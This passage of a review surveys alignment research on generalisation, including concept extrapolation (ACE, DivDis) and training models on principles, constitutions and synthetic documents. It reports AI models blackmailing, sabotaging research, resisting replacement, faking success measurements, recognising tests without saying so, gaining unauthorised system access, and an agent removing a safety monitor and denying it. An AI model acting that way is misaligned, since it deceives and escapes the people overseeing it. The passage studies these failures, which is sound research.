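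In the Waterbirds test, a classifier must decide whether a picture shows a waterbird or a landbird. The background usually matches the bird in the training pictures, so the classifier can learn to recognise water instead. ACE raised average accuracy from 84.7% with ordinary training to 92.8%, and accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 51.1% to 70.9%. The researchers used correct test labels to identify which classifier had learned which concept, which would require some human labels in practice.

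Those results also depended on a good guess about how often the two concepts disagree in the new data. ACE got the scores above when the minimum rate of disagreement was set at 50%, but at 10% it scored 53.9% on the worst combination, little better than ordinary training. Daniels and colleagues propose a way to estimate the figure without labels, but they chose the method's threshold using information from the test.

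They also tried ACE on small language models, in tasks where an AI agent might tamper with the measurements of its own success. In one dataset, the task is to tell whether a diamond is still in a vault when the sensors report that it is. ACE separated real successes from faked ones almost as well as the best method on this dataset, without using the untrusted measurements in training. On a second dataset, the best method beat ACE by a wider margin.

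In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn developed a similar method, DivDis. It learns several functions that fit the training labels, then picks one using a few labels from the new situation. Such methods can be fragile. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* found that using the second-best learning algorithm could lower accuracy by up to 20 points. The best algorithm depended on the unlabelled data, and keeping more functions did not solve the problem. ACE's developers acknowledge that the classifiers may also disagree about something irrelevant, so that neither has learned the intended concept.

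#### The objections

Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, who work on the risks of advanced AI, doubted in 2022 that the approach addresses the main danger. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares agrees that systems should ask about ambiguous data, but argues that this does not show how to make a highly capable system pursue the concept people choose. Bensinger adds that a more cautious image classifier has little in common with a safe general AI, and that calling it "aligned" could create a false sense of progress.

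Armstrong replied that philosophy and mathematics had taken the problem as far as they could for now, and that simple experiments were producing new insights. His colleague Rebecca Gorman agreed that the larger problem is different, but argued that researchers need a smaller version to study before advanced systems arrive.

The objection is stronger against concept extrapolation as a complete solution than against its use in labelling. A reward model that reveals an ambiguity in its training data is useful even if a policy later pursues some other goal. Checking the result is harder. When a reader of *Value generalisation 2 the missing hole in AIs abilities* asked how anyone could verify that an AI's actions meet its moral goals, the reply appealed to a good theory of generalisation and an algorithm that implements it. Armstrong said on AXRP that no theory shows that extending human values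 this way must work or must fail.

### Which methods need examples from the new situation?

Strictly speaking, a method extrapolates only if it uses no information from the new distribution. Several of the methods above use some.

| Method | Needs unlabelled new inputs | Needs labels for new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant or worst-group training | No | No |
| Varied inputs, including Crome | No | No |
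| Staying close to a pretrained model | No | No |
| Referral to a person | Yes, as each case arrives | Yes, for referred cases |
| ACE and DivDis | Yes, during training | Yes, a few to choose a reading |

Researchers can also use information from the new distribution by accident. If they try 20 settings and keep the one that scores best on the test environment, they have used its labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore report such results separately and say they are not a valid benchmark. The same problem can arise if the pretraining data already contains the supposedly new environment.

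Unlabelled examples are easy to collect for a chatbot already in use, because users send new prompts every day. A developer could run ACE or a similar method on those prompts and pay people to label the disputed cases. The labels would help with requests that recur, but would come too late for an AI agent whose first mistake in an unfamiliar situation causes serious harm.

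## Does teaching principles carry further than labelling examples?

In the experiments that compared the two approaches, explaining to a model why it should behave in a certain way carried over to new situations better than only showing it good behaviour. Doing both worked best. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, and from a few invented scenarios in which an AI agent can gain something by doing harm. Some models recognise these scenarios as tests. OpenAI found little lasting benefit from a related method.

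The principles come from a document that describes how a developer's models should behave and why. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. Developers hope that a model that has learned the reasons can apply them in situations its training didn't cover.

### Why Claude 4 misbehaved

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in the agentic misalignment scenarios described earlier. Nearly all of the alignment data (data meant to make a model behave as intended) used to train those models came from chats without tools. In the scenarios, the model worked alone and acted through tools.

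The researchers considered three explanations. The alignment training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other skills might have encouraged it, or the alignment data might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They think the gap was largely responsible. Many science fiction stories depict an AI that turns against people, and a model that treats the scenario as the start of such a story may continue it the same way.

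A test about sabotaging cancer research supports this account. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". Its alignment training apparently had more effect on the character called Claude than on other characters. The model still misbehaved fairly often under the name Claude.

The evidence against the other two explanations is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues point out that misbehaviour declined during further reinforcement learning, even in a model that had received none of their remedies. But that training used only tasks designed to teach harmlessness, so we can infer little from it about the effects of training for maths or coding. A remedy's success is also only indirect evidence of the cause, because good examples might suppress a behaviour whatever caused it.

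### Good actions and good reasons

The researchers first tried training on situations very similar to those in the tests. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing system. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the AI did nothing unethical. The table shows how often the trained models misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

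| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good actions in test-like dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good actions with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The small improvement to 15% is surprising, because every training example showed the right action in a situation much like the test. The researchers also tried selecting responses with the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF, which worked even less well. They believe the reward model, like Claude, was a poor judge of behaviour in this setting. The gap in the chat data may therefore have affected both Claude and the reward model that was supposed to correct it.

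The researchers added instructions to Claude's prompt so that it would write responses with better reasoning. The most effective set told Claude to oppose deception, admit uncertainty, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to people. The researchers removed the instructions before training, so the new model learned only from the responses.

In one such response, an AI could improve its standing by altering performance records. It refuses because that would be falsification, and proposes documenting why the performance measure is unfair and raising the problem through proper channels. Responses written without the extra instructions also avoided the unethical action but gave less attention to why it was wrong. Repeating some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 examples in each dataset gave similar results, so the number of examples does not explain the difference.

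#### Advice about someone else's dilemma

In the most efficient dataset, a user asks for advice about a situation where they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the model gives a thoughtful answer. The dataset contained no AI agents. With 3 million tokens of these conversations, the researchers matched the result from 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas.

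The advice model also did better on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on the test-like dilemmas had not reduced misbehaviour on that assessment. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it removes the warning sign without fixing much of the underlying problem.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice data in several steps:

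1. The researchers divided the constitution into sections and generated a difficult situation for each.
2. The model drafted the user's question and then revised it.
3. The model answered, with extra instructions to follow the constitution.
4. The model reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to match it as closely as possible.

The final rewrite accounted for most of the drop in misbehaviour. Without it, the rate was 19%, barely below the original 22%. Leaving out the revision of the questions raised the rate only to 2%, an increase that could be due to chance. Advice conversations therefore did little by themselves, and the benefit depended on the quality of the answers.

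This also complicates the comparison with the test-like data, whose responses did not go through the same rewriting. The 28-fold reduction in tokens may come partly from better answers and partly from the change in subject matter.

The same model wrote the answers and was trained on them. It could already give good answers when given the constitution and a chance to revise, and training made those answers more likely without either. As with some of the weak-to-strong results, much of the gain may come from drawing out abilities the model already had.

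These experiments show that examples with reasons can work better than examples without them, when a model has written both. They did not test human comparisons of how agents behave, and a large set of careful human judgements might also work well.

### Teaching through documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the model's default behaviour. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which continues a pretrained model's training on texts that a language model has written in the style of ordinary pretraining material. These texts discussed Claude's constitution or told stories about AIs that behave well. They then gave the model a small amount of ordinary chat training to teach it to hold a conversation.

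A large set of these documents, with an emphasis on positive stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures are not comparable with those in the table because they cover only blackmail and the baseline was a pretrained model with a little chat training. The 22% was an average over three tests of the finished Claude Sonnet 4.

Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution more accurately, and invented less about it, than models trained on the same documents converted into questions and answers. The advantage was smaller on open-ended questions. The researchers suggest that models learn most of their facts from documents in pretraining and learn from chats mainly how to use those facts. A model trained to answer questions about unfamiliar facts may even learn that an assistant makes things up.

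Stories reduced misbehaviour even when they did not resemble the tests. One set of about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) showed AIs setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations, and narrated the characters' thoughts. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the comparison. The researchers do not know whether the psychological themes mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked as well.

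A model could memorise the constitution without acting on it. Experimental models that recalled it better also answered open questions better and blackmailed less. But the models had trained on different amounts of text, so this correlation does not show that knowing the constitution caused the better behaviour. Models also described "what Claude thinks" differently from "what you think", and this difference remained in the later Claude Opus 4.5.

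#### Adding tools that nobody needs

A simpler remedy was to vary the existing chat tasks. The researchers added descriptions of tools to tasks in which a user makes a harmful request, and gave the model longer and more varied background instructions. The user's request stayed the same, and the tools did not help answer it. When these tasks were included in reinforcement learning, misbehaviour on the agent tests fell somewhat faster. Because the background instructions changed too, the result does not show how much the tool descriptions contributed.

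The effects of the different methods added up. To check whether they lasted, the researchers applied reinforcement learning to four versions of a small Claude model, one with only generic training and three also trained on documents about the constitution. The three kept their advantage throughout, though the reinforcement learning again targeted only harmlessness.

### The same examples can teach different values

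A set of examples is usually consistent with several principles. Armstrong would ask a person which one is meant. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) instead resolve the ambiguity in advance by training the model on documents that explain the intended principle.

Their simplest experiment used conversations in which an assistant says which cheeses it prefers, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, for American things, or only for certain cheeses. The researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by attachment to American culture. They then trained both copies on the same cheese conversations.

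The affordability model favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The America model took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly, so the conversations helped turn the values described in the documents into behaviour.

#### A harder test, and deliberative alignment

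Li and colleagues then tried the method on misbehaviour by AI agents. They wrote a specification about self-preservation, which explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also uses Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage a calm attitude to replacement. They trained the models first on documents about the specification, then on single-turn conversations that followed its principles. The test again used agentic misalignment scenarios, in which the models faced replacement.

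For comparison, the researchers used a version of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about written principles before it answers. They copied only its first stage, in which the model imitates conversations that include this reasoning.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with reasoning (deliberative alignment) | 48% | 14% |
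| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The deliberative alignment figures are evidence of transfer, since the training used short chats and the test used long tasks with tools. The transfer was much stronger in the newer Qwen3. These results do not measure OpenAI's full method, which also includes reinforcement learning.

Much of the documents' advantage was that the models needed fewer conversations. With the documents, Qwen3 needed about a tenth as many conversations to reach a given result when the conversations included reasoning, and about a sixtieth as many when they did not. However, with up to 80,000 conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 reached almost zero misbehaviour with or without the documents. A harder test would be needed to tell whether the documents still add anything at that scale.

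The test was also more familiar than it looks. Its format was new, but the specification dealt directly with the temptation to avoid replacement. Kutasov and colleagues' test was harder in this respect, because Claude's constitution does not mention their scenarios.

### Rules, reasons and judgement

Developers disagree about what such a text should contain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes OpenAI's text as a set of rules for action and Claude's constitution as emphasizing character and virtue. General values apply more widely than rules, which may not cover a new case, but they are harder to check and leave more room for interpretation.

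Li and colleagues tested both approaches by extending a specification of five rules. One version explained the values behind each rule, and another of the same length divided the rules into many detailed subrules. Both reduced misbehaviour compared with the five rules alone.

Detailed subrules and explanations both made models less likely to reinterpret their own safety rules to justify a harmful act, but explanations helped more. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the rate fell from 6% to 2% with subrules and to zero with explanations. This is evidence for giving reasons, but it comes from five rules and one type of scenario.

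OpenAI revised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the change to models taking more consequential actions and needing good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company wants its models to apply human values in unfamiliar situations.

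In passages of the new text that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI argues that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases people did not anticipate, where its abilities would be most useful. OpenAI also warns against the opposite mistake, in which a model privately decides what someone "really" wants and so replaces that person's judgement with its own. For example, if a user asks the model to send an angry email, it can point out that they may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of their regret as their decision.

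A model taught principles can also generalize a mistake. If its idea of what is good for people is slightly wrong, it may apply that idea in situations where no instruction would stop it. OpenAI limits this risk with a chain of command that ranks its own instructions above those of developers and users. OpenAI also says it does not want models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. If it trained them to choose which instructions to obey by judging what benefits humanity, it would have to settle moral questions for a very wide public.

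A specification can also have coverage problems. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they do not teach a reader or a model what to do in difficult cases. Preference datasets have a similar weakness when raters skip the prompts they find hardest.

Writing principles down does not ensure that a model follows them. OpenAI measures compliance with its Model Spec, and its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. Among earlier models, those that reasoned before answering complied noticeably more often, which is consistent with the idea behind deliberative alignment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI is testing new training methods to teach the values. A week before the revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety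 monitor and then denied it.

### A negative result from OpenAI

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported much weaker effects from training on documents. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose a good action, one on the same number about AIs that choose a bad action, and one on neither. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks.

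On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the model trained on good examples did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst, as expected. However, the differences were smaller than in the study by Tice and colleagues that supplied the documents.

The pattern disappeared in more realistic tests. On most tests of chat behaviour, the model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples scored similarly, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. The model trained on good examples did better in a blackmail scenario, but the one trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

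Documents about bad AIs may have helped because they made AI misbehaviour more prominent, whatever the characters did. The OpenAI researchers suggest this could make it easier for a model to learn good behaviour later. It could also make the model better at recognising tests, in which case the improved scores would be misleading.

Several differences could explain why Anthropic's experiments turned out better. OpenAI's documents described invented situations and did not explain a specification for the model itself. OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, whereas Li and colleagues found that documents worked far better when examples of good behaviour followed them. OpenAI's models also went through extensive training in reasoning, while Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the benefit persisted during training for harmlessness. These experiments therefore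 don't establish whether the benefit of Anthropic's documents would survive long training for other skills.

Kutasov and colleagues write that Anthropic has applied their techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, and that alignment improved substantially. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which instead trained on the test-like dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The models also differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of teaching principles.

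### What a good score can hide

Kutasov and colleagues list several limits of their work. Their tests cover a finite set of failures, so a score of zero does not rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. They ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized models, and other companies may get different results with other models and training systems. They do not fully understand why documents work better than chats. The methods also would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning rewarded cheating.

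A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. The experimental models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they could not have read about it, but they could still have noticed that a situation was artificial. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero on Anthropic's misalignment tests and attributes this to the model realising it was being tested. Training on thousands of artificial dilemmas might have taught it to recognise them, though that is a guess.

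This awareness does not always appear in what a model writes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*) developed a method that translates a model's internal activity into readable text. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they used it to find cases in which the model had apparently recognised an evaluation without mentioning it. Reading a model's answers is therefore not enough to establish that it believed a scenario was real.

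Harmful behaviour has also occurred outside simulated settings. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. In a separate evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The evaluators had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security. But it also identifies two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had probably used its newer alignment methods on Mythos 5. If so, those methods did not eliminate a failure much like the one they were meant to address.

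In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team investigates such failures, but it did not support this judgement with a controlled comparison of training methods. The judgement still bears on the earlier results because the team made it seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, when the company had more experience with the methods.

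The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that the most obvious training data generalised badly, and that better data helped on their tests. They also found that the model did not fully identify with the Claude character, which could explain why changes to that character sometimes have a narrow effect. Lindsey warns that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. If that continues, developers will find it harder to tell whether a model behaves well for the reasons they tried to teach.

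### Where the human work goes

Teaching principles lets people write a text and check how models apply it, instead of judging thousands of responses. In the advice dataset, people wrote the constitution and designed the procedure, while a model produced the conversations. If a model costs $15 per million tokens and writes five drafts of everything, 3 million tokens of finished text would cost about $225. A specialist who wrote 500 words an hour at $90 would need roughly 4,400 hours to produce as much text, which would cost about $400,000 before the vendor's share.

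Checking the text takes much longer than generating it. Three million tokens is about 2.2 million words, which one person could read in 150 hours. Paying for that reading would cost about $21,000 including the vendor's share, the same as 120 specialist comparisons. Li and colleagues used 41 million tokens of documents in one experiment. Reading them all would take one person more than a working year, so people could realistically check only a sample.

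An unclear sentence in a constitution can affect every document a model derives from it, whereas a careless rater spoils only the comparisons they judged. The model doing the rewriting has to interpret the sentence, much as a model supplying AI feedback has to interpret its instructions. Kutasov and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4 over the more capable Claude Opus 4 to do the rewriting, because Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove. They could make this choice only because they already had a test for that misbehaviour.

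Written principles also do not remove the need for preference data. Anthropic's process still includes reinforcement learning, and Kutasov and colleagues say their methods cannot replace good rewards. Principles give little guidance on which of two stories is funnier or which explanation a beginner will find easier. OpenAI removed most of the detailed style guidance from its Model Spec and wants style to adapt to what people prefer, which requires some evidence of their preferences.

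Even the design of the training may need less human work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known problems, including deception and flattery, and had them propose training methods and data. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting from the researchers' ideas did not improve the agents' results. All ten problems already had public tests for measuring progress. Before agents could work in this way on a failure that nobody has noticed yet, people would have to find it and work out how to measure it.
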